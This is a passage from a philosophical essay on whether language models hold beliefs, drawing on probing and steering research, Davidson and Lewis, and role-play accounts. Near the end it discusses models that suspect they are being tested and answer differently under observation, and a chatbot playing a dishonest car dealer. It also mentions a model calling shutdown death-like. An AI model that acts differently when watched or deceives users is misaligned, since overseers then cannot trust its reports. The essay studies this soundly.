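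Use alone can be misleading. In one experiment Chalmers describes, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". We would expect someone who believed the tower was in Rome to give both answers, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief.

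The network that learned Othello from lists of moves does better. Probes could read the board from its activations, which satisfies the information principle, and the researchers then intervened to test whether the network used this information. A player can place a disc in Othello only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own. Suppose it is Black's turn, d4 and e4 hold black discs, and f4 is empty. A black disc on f4 would trap nothing in that row, but if the disc on e4 were white, Black could play on f4. When the researchers changed the activations that stood for a black disc on a square into those for a white one, the network produced moves that suited a white disc there, although the moves in its input still implied a black one, which showed that it used what the probe had found to select its moves.

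This still doesn't establish exactly what the state represents. Friedman and Duede note that researchers get very different results from the Othello network if they classify discs by whether they belong to the player about to move instead of by colour. A disc can be both black and that player's, and the network may track only one of these properties.

### What the word "not" revealed

Probes for truth have a less encouraging history. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies, and found that the probes could usually tell true statements from false ones on a new subject. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

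| Subject | Ordinary statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on negations from the other subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have been right about half the time. On scientific facts, the probes did worse. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have been right about a negated statement only when it was wrong about the original, or about 18% of the time, while one that tracked truth would have stayed near 82%. These probes fell in between, so they had apparently learned a feature that correlated with truth in their training material but did not reliably reverse when a statement was negated. The results in the final column are the most damaging, because those probes were trained on the original statements with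 their labels, as well as hundreds of negations about another subject.

Levinstein and Herrmann also trained contrast-consistent probes on pairs of a statement and its negation. Their shorter account, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, gives losses between 0.002 and 0.004 for the simplest probes. A probe would get about the same loss by assigning a probability of 0.95 to one sentence in each pair and 0.05 to the other. But these probes were right only 53% to 56% of the time. They had learned to detect which sentence contained the negation, and probabilities assigned on that basis are coherent but have nothing to do with truth. Subtracting the average activations for each kind of sentence should have prevented this, but it didn't.

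Later work partly explained these failures. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that large enough models separate true statements from false ones along a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of change in the activations. But the direction seemed to differ between affirmative and negated statements, even when both were about cities. Lennart Bürger and colleagues then argued that there are two directions, a general one that points from false to true in both kinds of statement and a polarity-sensitive one that reverses in negated statements.

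A probe that mixes the general and polarity-sensitive directions can fail on negated statements. Suppose it gives a true affirmative statement 1 point for the general direction and 1.5 for the polarity-sensitive one. True affirmative statements then score 2.5 and false ones −2.5. The 1.5 changes sign for negated statements, so true ones score 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and false ones score 0.5. The probe gets every negated statement wrong, but researchers who tested it only on affirmative statements would miss this because it gets all of those right.

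### Four requirements

Herrmann and Levinstein drew on these failures when they proposed four requirements for a belief-like representation. They themselves connect two of these, accuracy and coherence, with Davidson and Lewis. The other two also have rough counterparts in those philosophers' work.

| Requirement | What the internal state must do | Nearest principle in Davidson | Nearest principle in Lewis |
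| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Be right on subjects the model should know | Correspondence | Charity |
| Coherence | Obey logic and probability, and survive rewording | Coherence | Rationalization, which needs attitudes coherent enough to compare options |
| Uniformity | Mark truth in the same way across subjects | None | None for beliefs; Generativity asks for simple rules of language |
| Use | Help to determine the output as a belief would | The link between preference and credence in the unified theory | Rationalization |

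A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. Coherence here covers more than the probability axioms. A method that reads the model's attitude to "Paris is in France" and to "Proust was a French author" must also work on the two sentences joined by "and". It should give the same reading for "the cup is to the right of the dog" as for "the dog is to the left of the cup".

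Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement matches Davidson's principle better than Lewis's. Lewis asked what Karl ought to believe given his life, which could include that whales are fish. Herrmann and Levinstein want a model's beliefs to be mostly true, partly because true beliefs would help explain why it performs so well.

The parity reply does not support uniformity, because neither philosopher required a person's beliefs about cities and about numbers to look alike inside the head. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that uniformity goes against the spirit of theories that do without internal representations, but they defend it as a practical requirement that lets researchers extend a probe to new subjects. If a model tracked truth in a different way for each subject, they would say that it had beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them. So if a probe works on one subject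 and fails on another, that is weak evidence that the model has no beliefs.

The use requirement guards against a mistake that a test of accuracy can't detect. In Levinstein and Herrmann's example, someone forecasts share prices by listening to an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, since he buys shares based on his own predictions. Likewise, a probe trained for accuracy may extract a correct answer from activations that lead the model to a different one.

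They leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. We expect a person's beliefs to stay much the same from day to day and to change when new evidence comes in. They thought it too early to demand this of models, whose memory usually ended with the conversation. The question is more pressing for an agent that must rely in the afternoon on something it found out that morning.

### A test of all four

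Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four requirements. They trained linear probes, which take weighted sums of activations, on each network's residual stream and attention heads. The residual stream is a running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, and the attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

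The larger models distinguished strongly between true and false statements, so they did well on accuracy. To test use, Mendozza and Søgaard steered the models by shifting their activations, as they ran, along the direction a probe had found. This reliably changed the models' subsequent behavior. Training on varied material produced directions that stayed consistent across subjects, as uniformity requires. Coherence was only moderate. They measured it with calibrated probes, whose scores should match how often statements with that score are true, and by applying probes trained on one set of statements to another. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads.

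Coherence, which contrast-consistent search presumes, was thus the weakest result. Errors in the probes may partly explain this. The best recent models give highly coherent probabilities when researchers ask for them, and a probe that reads a coherent state imperfectly will produce incoherent numbers. The finding on uniformity also needs care, because a probe trained on varied material may have found whatever works for all of it. Subjects left out of the training provide a harder test.

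Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard theories, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief if it has the right causes and effects, so this is the right type of evidence for them and for Lewis. It would not satisfy Davidson, who thought we must interpret a speaker in a world we share with her.

### Belief and acceptance

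Friedman and Duede object that a state could meet all these requirements and be an acceptance rather than a belief. The philosopher Michael Bratman defined acceptance as treating a proposition as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. Suppose a host thinks there is a 5% chance that her guest is allergic to nuts. She leaves nuts out of the meal, reads every label and warns the other cooks, just as she would if she were sure. She accepts that he is allergic but doesn't believe it, since she would bet against it at even odds.

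What the host accepts guides her actions, combines logically with her other assumptions and might be true. People also accept propositions on every subject, so none of the four requirements rules out acceptance. According to Friedman and Duede, we tell belief from acceptance by changing the situation. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. The host would stop treating the guest as allergic if he were only coming for a glass of water, even though she had learned nothing new about him.

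We could try this with the agent that reported a backup. If the internal state that a probe decodes as "there is a backup" disappears when deleting the database becomes more dangerous but the evidence stays the same, it looks like acceptance. If it disappears when the agent finds an empty backup folder, it looks more like belief. The contrast isn't always so clear. Some philosophers think one person can have different beliefs in different contexts, so on their view a state that comes and goes with the context could still be a belief.

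Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should start with behaviour. They recommend varying a model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can draw on. They take as their example research on electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Biologists had been applying signals across the whole fish. They realized only after watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly came from other fish, and that prey produced much more localized ones. When they applied localized signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

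The biologists still needed to look inside the fish, and they used its behaviour to decide where to look. Researchers can take a probe's reading of the same statement in every context that Friedman and Duede recommend, with high and low stakes, and before and after new evidence. Friedman and Duede allow that someone might design a set of statements and situations for this, but consider it a separate research task. Their objection is therefore about the evidence so far. Observing the host read labels once would not distinguish belief from acceptance either.

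### What steering can show

Steering is the obvious reply to the charge that probes find patterns the model does not use. It resembles raising Karl's credence in rain directly, without showing him a forecast, and seeing whether he picks up his umbrella. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements were true or false, and changed the answers by moving the activations from the true side to the false side. But a shift that makes a model answer "False" may affect only its choice of that word. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) goes further, denying that probes and steering target concepts at all, and relates a probe's scores to the answers a model gives.

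Researchers can address the narrower worry with tasks that don't require the model to judge truth. If they push a model's reading of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false, the model should stop recommending umbrellas to people going out in the rain. Another such task is inference. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed statements after other sentences that supported or contradicted them. They found that probes' readings responded to this context, and that the directions the probes used played a causal part in the model's inferences. Influencing inferences is closer to what a belief does than changing an answer from "True" to "False".

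Steering sometimes fails even when a probe succeeds. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examines errors by two fairly small models, including errors on medical exam questions. Signs of the errors could be read from the activations, but adding the same fixed shift each time did not correct them. Perhaps the models did not use the information, or perhaps they used it in a way that one fixed shift can't reproduce. Because of this second possibility, failed steering is weaker evidence against a belief than successful steering is for one.

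Even a success doesn't distinguish belief from acceptance, since making the host accept that her guest is allergic would also change what she cooks. To tell them apart, we can check whether behaviour changes by the right amount. Suppose a calibrated probe reads the model's credence in rain as 0.1, and researchers steer the model until the probe reads 0.5. They then ask the model whether various people should take an umbrella. Someone who minds getting wet w times as much as carrying an umbrella should take one if the credence in rain is above 1/w.

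| How much worse getting wet is | Advice at a credence of 0.1 | Advice at a credence of 0.5 | Advice if the model treats rain as settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 times | Take it | Take it | Take it |
| 5 times | Leave it | Take it | Take it |
| 1.5 times | Leave it | Leave it | Take it |

If steering changes only the middle row, the state works like a credence. If it changes the bottom row too, the model may be treating rain as settled, or the shift may just make the words "take it" more likely. The probe's reading should also stay at 0.5 in all three rows, because how much someone minds getting wet isn't evidence about the weather. This test applies Lewis's Rationalization principle, with the researchers controlling the credence. They still have to assume that the model is trying to give good advice.

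## Whether one believer stands behind a model's text

An interpreter who works out what Karl believes never has to ask whose beliefs she has found, because Karl has one body and one life, and the words he speaks are his own. But the network behind a language model can write as a doctor in one conversation and as a swindler in the next, and it learned to do both from text by people who had beliefs of their own. A critic could start from this difference to argue against treating models and people alike.

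### Coherence borrowed from the authors

If a parrot recites a proof, the proof's coherence is evidence about whoever taught the parrot. A model's coherent output may similarly reflect the coherence of the people who wrote its training text.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot built from a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Developers put a script before the user's first message, with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue. The model continues the script in whatever way its training text makes likely, so it writes what such an assistant would say. If the user asks for the capital of France, "Paris" is the answer that fits the character. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that with these systems "it is role-play all the way down", and that it makes little sense to speak literally of their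 beliefs.

They apply this to mistakes too. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and the model names France, the 2018 winners, as the champions. A person who did this would have a false belief. On their account, the model is playing a knowledgeable and truthful person from 2018, and the belief belongs to that character.

In a 2023 essay on York University's news site, YFile, the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a related difficulty, which they call the gaming problem. They are writing about sentience, the capacity to feel, but their reasoning also applies to belief. When a Google engineer asked the chatbot LaMDA about its fears, it replied that being turned off would be exactly like death. From a person, those words would be evidence of fear. But LaMDA had learned from text containing plenty of information about which descriptions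 of feelings people find believable, so even without any intent to deceive, it might well have given that reply whether or not it felt anything.

Training on human text can make consistent answers almost useless as evidence of belief. Suppose 90% of systems with beliefs would answer a set of questions consistently, but only 10% of systems without beliefs would. Consistent answers are then nine times as likely from a system with beliefs as from one without. If training on human text raises the 10% to 85%, they are only about 1.06 times as likely (0.9 / 0.85).

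Octopuses have never read what people write about pain, so when an octopus shows many different signs of pain, the best explanation is that it feels pain. An AI system could produce such signs by copying what people say. Andrews and Birch therefore want tests of deeper features that it couldn't acquire this way, such as the kind of computation it performs. They admit that nobody yet knows which features to look for.

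Belief is harder to fake than pain. Andrews and Birch describe a robotic patient that researchers at Imperial College London built for training doctors. It makes a pained face when it registers pressure, without needing to feel pain. An actor can also play a chess champion in a film without knowing the rules, because the script supplies the moves. But to beat challengers from the audience, the actor would need to be able to play chess. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point about training. A network that represents some physics will be better at predicting the next word of a physics textbook, so learning to predict text may lead a network to represent the world. They add that people also learn from statistical patterns, and nobody concludes from this that people lack understanding.

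Imitation also does not easily explain why some models are more coherent than the people they learned from. In the election study, GPT-5's probabilities came much closer to adding up correctly than people's did. GPT-5 could have learned from textbooks that the probabilities should add up to 1, but it still had to apply that rule to its own numbers, which is more than repeating what somebody wrote.

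A model could most easily pass a test by imitation if the answers appear in its training text, as with the Linda problem or the question "Do you have beliefs?" Passing by imitation is much harder when nobody has written about the subject, as with the protein classes that Filbry and colleagues invented. It is harder still when the test examines internal states, as when researchers changed the Othello network's record of a disc.

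The imitation argument therefore removes some of the evidence for machine belief, but it doesn't revive an objection in principle. Shanahan's later work suggests as much. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) argues that more literal talk of belief becomes increasingly legitimate as developers give these systems ways to consult the outside world. An agent that looks up the World Cup result, for example, can correct an answer that dates from 2018. The 2023 paper was also about base models, and it left open how far role play describes models with further training.

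### Whether the outputs mean anything

Davidson's interpreter starts with sentences that a speaker holds true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models don't have those intentions. If they are right, the interpreter of a language model has nothing to start from.

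In an example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is really a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally take her to be talking about that. But most of us would say her statement was false, because she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to words that aren't ambiguous. Any string of sounds or letters could mean anything in some possible language, so speakers' attitudes must tie it to one meaning. These attitudes need not be conscious. Sita has a concept for each kind of bat, and her meaning depends on which concept is part of the thought that makes her speak.

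They deny that a model has anything similar, for several reasons. The software that prepares the text gives "bat" the same code whatever it means. As far as they can see, training rewards the model only for predicting tokens. The same type of network can also process images, proteins or the brain activity of a fish, and they see no way for it to detect that its numbers stand for language.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point about "bat" holds only for the network's first step. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer then updates a token's activations with information from the tokens before it, so "bat" can have different activations in a story about a cave and a story about a baseball game. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own standard, a state that corresponded to the animal and led the model to write "bat" would be a good candidate for an implicit intention. Researchers can use probes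 and steering to investigate whether a model has such states. The point about fish would count against people too, because nothing in the pulses that reach a neuron shows whether they began in the eye or the ear.

Actions can also help us interpret an agent's words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye mention that "bat" might refer to a .bat file, a kind of computer program. If an agent writes that it will run the bat and then runs a .bat file, we have the same reason to choose that meaning as we would with a human programmer.

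Others have looked for a source of meaning that doesn't require the model to have intentions. A photocopy of a book means what the book means, although the photocopier intends nothing, and Lederman and Mahowald suggest that even a model's new sentences may inherit their meaning from human text. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* appeals instead to the intentions behind a system's design. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply to the comparison with copying by imagining a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different word meanings. A model that learned from this community's text would plausibly end up with the same settings as one that learned from ours, so the learning process isn't sensitive to meaning.

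An example from Lewis weakens this reply. Pierre has heard of a city called Londres and believes that it is pretty. If people had used that name for Bristol, Pierre's mind could have been exactly the same, but his belief would have been about Bristol. We don't conclude that "Londres" means nothing when he says it. English* changes every word at once, but it still shows only that meaning depends partly on a speaker's surroundings.

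Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a model's outputs are meaningless but that we can still learn from them by treating them as if a competent speaker had written them, much as we might read a sentence that an ant had accidentally traced in the sand. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that the model has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein compare the model to someone who recites French sentences without knowing French. We can ask whether the sentences mean anything when he says them, but he certainly has beliefs. Davidson's interpreter couldn't proceed if the output were meaningless, but Lewis's could work out the model's attitudes first and treat the output as more behaviour.

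A critic who argues that models lack beliefs because their output is meaningless would have to rely on the claim that models lack the relevant attitudes, but the interpreter was trying to find out whether they have them. The reasons for that claim concern how networks work, so better knowledge of networks could overturn it. This argument also raises the amount of evidence needed to attribute beliefs to models, but doesn't rule out that they have them.

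### Network, character or conversation

Shanahan and colleagues describe a game of 20 questions in which a chatbot is asked to think of an object and the user tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Suppose the chatbot has answered that the object is metal, fits in a pocket and is not a tool. The user gives up, and the chatbot says it was a coin. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may say it was a medal, which fits the earlier answers equally well. The chatbot's answers were coherent, but it had never settled on an object.

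They think a chatbot's character works the same way. At each point the text so far fits a range of possible characters, and the range narrows as the conversation continues. They note that a chatbot can easily avoid the problem in the game by writing down an object where the user can't see it. Many current models could do this in the reasoning they write out before they answer. But we still have to decide what the believer is, and what counts as a contradiction depends on that choice.

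| Possible believer | What counts as a contradiction | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The network | Conflicting answers in any two conversations | It writes lines for characters who disagree |
| The character | Conflicting answers wherever that character appears | The text may fit several characters at once |
| The conversation | Conflicting answers within one conversation | A user can change the character partway through |

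Chalmers identifies the believer with the conversation. In his Simons Foundation seminar, he described the quasi-agents we talk to as virtual entities bound to memory threads. Congdon sets out the reasoning in Chalmers's paper. The network's parameters are only numbers, and do nothing until a machine runs them. The machine isn't the believer either, because one machine serves many users and a conversation can move between machines without anyone noticing. The thread continues through such moves, as a series of steps that each receive the earlier conversation as memory.

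Goldstein takes a similar view in a comment on a blog post by pauldfr. He regards each conversation as roughly its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires, and thinks it is a mistake to look for a single set for the whole model. He and Levinstein give the example of a model that writes poetry one day and plays chess the next, where the chess player wants to win and has no interest in poetry.

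Congdon objects that a single instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs. If they are so easy to displace, he thinks, we are describing a prediction of what a character would say, not a psychological state. He also expects that two models could take turns producing the tokens of one reply and still write coherent text, which would make it hard to say which thread the reply belonged to.

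Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, show how far a change of character reaches inside a network. They gave Google's Gemma 3 questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" with both possible answers, and used labels to train a probe to tell the factual answers from the others. Then they told the model that it was opposite day and showed it a few reversed answers. The probe began to score false answers as more factual than true ones. It might have learned only which answer the situation called for, so they retrained it with opposite-day examples included.

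Next they gave Gemma a conversation it had not written, in which a chatbot talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the true one, then added up the differences. The total stayed roughly the same for basic facts, but it became negative for questions about the conversation's own subject, meaning that the probe scored the false answers higher overall. A science fiction story had a much weaker effect when the prompt clearly presented it as a story.

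The conversation may have persuaded the network, but it is more likely that the probe was tracking the opinion of whichever character was speaking. When Lampinen and colleagues used a script in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious, the probe's readings swung back and forth. Someone listening to a debate doesn't usually change her mind every time the other side speaks. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's representations adapt to the role the conversation calls for. They also found that steering the model along one direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

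This probe was trained with labels. A coherence-based probe is more likely to pick up a character's opinions instead of the model's, since a character's opinions can be coherent too. Probes trained without labels had already picked up Alice's opinion of a film instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to keep confusing a simulated character's knowledge with the model's. But they found that with a model trained to follow instructions, Alice had to repeat her opinion emphatically before the probes picked it up as clearly, so later training may reduce the problem.

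People's beliefs also vary with the situation. A man may know at work that Monday is a public holiday, yet at home plan to visit the bank on Monday. Philosophers call such beliefs fragmented. We still treat him as one believer, partly because he carries his memories from work to home and will change his plans once he notices the conflict. A model normally carries no memories from one conversation to another, so it can't notice when they contradict each other.

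On the other hand, both conversations use the same network, and Lampinen and colleagues found that its treatment of basic facts hardly changed. Whether we attribute a belief to the network or to the conversation therefore makes little difference for basic facts, but it matters a great deal for the subject of a role play, and researchers have to say which one they mean. A probe trained on isolated statements may show how the network treats a statement outside a role play, but researchers can't assume that it will measure the same thing an hour into a conversation.

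This means that a model can contradict itself between conversations without any one agent having contradictory beliefs, but it does not show that there is no believer. Explaining contradictions this way needs limits, because an interpreter who can invent a new character for every contradiction can never be shown wrong. She should be able to tell from the prompt which character is present before she sees its answers. With that restriction, changing characters make beliefs harder to find, so a researcher needs readings from many contexts, but finding them is still possible in principle.

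### Karl and others of his kind

People have the same kind of brain, which may be why we can trust them to have beliefs when they act as we do. Lewis allowed for this in a postscript to his 1974 paper. He had asked for the best interpretation of Karl alone, but he came to think this was right only if Karl was the only one of his kind.

Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, gives the example of a mass-produced calculator. In calculators of this model, a certain hardware state amounts to having the number 6099241494 stored in register 17, because of what that state does. In one defective calculator, the state has different effects. We would still say that the number is in register 17, because that is what the state amounts to in other calculators of the model. Similarly, Karl might want to be famous even if nothing he does suggests it, because he is in the state that plays the role of wanting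 fame in most people. The correct interpretation of Karl follows from the best scheme for his whole kind, and that scheme must also cover ways that members of the kind might have been. Exceptions must be rare, because a state that usually failed to play the role of wanting fame would not be the desire for fame.

Lewis's theory requires a believer to belong to a kind, but it doesn't have to be ours. Copies of a language model are at least as good an example of a kind as the calculators. The copies all have the same settings, and a popular model may be running in a huge number of conversations at once. An interpreter can look for the scheme that fits the copies best overall, and should then interpret one strange conversation by the standards of the rest.

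It is less clear how wide the kind should be. It might include every conversation that uses the network, only those in which the network plays a part, or every model with similar training. Lewis held that if different choices of kind give Karl conflicting attitudes, Karl's attitudes are to that extent indeterminate. We can credit Karl only with the attitudes that every choice gives him or, more boldly, with all the attitudes that any choice gives him.

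Suppose that in the chakra conversation, a pattern of activations that normally goes with statements the network treats as true also goes with the role-play claim that the chatbot is a god. If the kind includes all the network's conversations, the best scheme may identify the pattern with belief, and then this conversation involves the belief that the chatbot is a god. If the kind includes only role play, the pattern may show only that the character believes it. Both schemes can include the belief that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. On the cautious option, we would credit the model with the belief about sound and leave the other undecided.

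Our shared nature still matters as evidence, because each of us knows one human mind from the inside and can expect others to resemble it. We lack this evidence about models. That is a reason to study them more closely, but on Lewis's account it doesn't prevent them from having beliefs.

### Similar outputs and inner experience

Jessica Hullman, whose satirical seminar compared machine and human beliefs in passing, has since attacked one version of the comparison directly. In a May 2026 post, *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense*, she considers the argument that it is unfair to expect faithful reports from AI because people can't report their own reasoning or beliefs faithfully either. She calls this bad logic. Human and machine reports may look alike, but we have no solid reason to think similar processes produce them.

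Hullman's point is a good objection to anyone who infers from similar reports that a model must be like us inside. The parity reply doesn't depend on that inference. Its claim is that presuming coherence can't be wrong in principle, since we presume it with people, and this could be true even if models and people work in completely different ways. Hullman's point matters more on the evidential reading of charity, which requires a reason to think that what works for people will work for models. Similar answers are a poor reason, but researchers can get a better one by examining the processes themselves, as they did with the Othello network.

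Hullman's other argument is that we have words such as "belief" and "reasoning" partly because we notice more and less genuine versions of these things in ourselves. Someone in a meeting can make sensible remarks on autopilot and feel the difference between that and really thinking. Hullman thinks noticing such differences is how we came to believe that reasoning and belief exist at all. The words work well among people because we assume that others also know what it is like to have an inner life.

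If belief requires inner experience, a critic can cite a model's possible lack of it as the kind of difference that premise 2 of the parity reply allows. Coherent text would then not be enough to establish that a model had beliefs unless we also had reason to think it had experiences. This difference between models and people is the one most likely to revive an objection in principle.

But the way we learned a word doesn't settle what it applies to. We learned "hot" from how things feel, and we now apply it to the centre of the sun, which nobody has felt. People also hold many beliefs without any accompanying experience. A woman in a dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Her belief might depend on her ability to have experiences when awake, but that claim needs a separate argument, and anyone who follows Lewis in defining belief by its normal causes and effects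 will reject it.

Hullman claims less than the critic needs. In the comments under her post, she says that people can keep using such words for machines where they are helpful, but that it is awkward to separate some parts of these concepts from others that have been essential to our believing in them. One commenter doubts that the experience plays any causal role, and suggests that it may be only a by-product of whatever produces the output. Until someone shows that belief requires experience, her argument is a reason to be careful with the word "belief" but doesn't refute the parity reply.

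### Subjects that suspect a test

Recent models often write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. Lewis expected Karl's beliefs to show in what he was disposed to say, unless he had a special reason for deception or secrecy. Someone who thinks an examiner is watching may have such a reason. If a job applicant praises teamwork at every interview, we still don't know whether she likes working with other people. Likewise, a model's coherent answers in a test may show only how it answers in tests.

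Shanahan and colleagues suggest how to recognize deception from a model's behaviour, though they regard the deceiver as a character the model plays. If a model is making something up, its answer will vary widely each time we regenerate it. If it is playing someone who is honestly mistaken, it will give much the same answer each time. A deceiver may be just as consistent with one listener, but will have to give different answers to listeners who know different things.

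In one thought experiment, a chatbot plays a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage.

| | What the dealer says about the mileage | What the dealer says about the age |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer who knows the mileage | The truth | A lie |
| Buyer who knows the age | A lie | The truth |

A researcher can expose the dealer by playing both buyers in separate conversations, but only if the model treats the buyers as real. If it takes both for testers, it may tell both the truth, and the researcher will conclude that it is honest. She therefore has to vary the cues that suggest a test as well as what the buyers know.

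Researchers could try to get round the problem by probing the model's activations, which might represent the car as old even when the model writes that it is new. But a probe's readings can change with the role that a conversation calls for, and being a test subject may be one of those roles. A probe that researchers have checked only during tests may therefore be unreliable elsewhere.

The worry that a model is hiding its beliefs can hardly support an objection in principle, because anyone who has that worry already supposes that the model has beliefs. A sceptic could answer that a model's suspicion that it is being tested is imitation too. Andrews and Birch point out that the training data already contains discussions of how an AI might convince people of its sentience, and it surely contains discussions of AI tests as well. But even an imitated suspicion can change a model's answers, so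 researchers have to allow for it.

Lewis's interpreter could easily allow for Karl's suspicion that he was being tested, because she knew how he would talk if he thought nobody was listening. Researchers can approximate that knowledge by rerunning a model from the same point with the signs of a test removed. If its answers stay the same, the suspicion probably wasn't shaping them. If they change, the researcher needs to know what the model is trying to achieve before she can tell which answers to believe.
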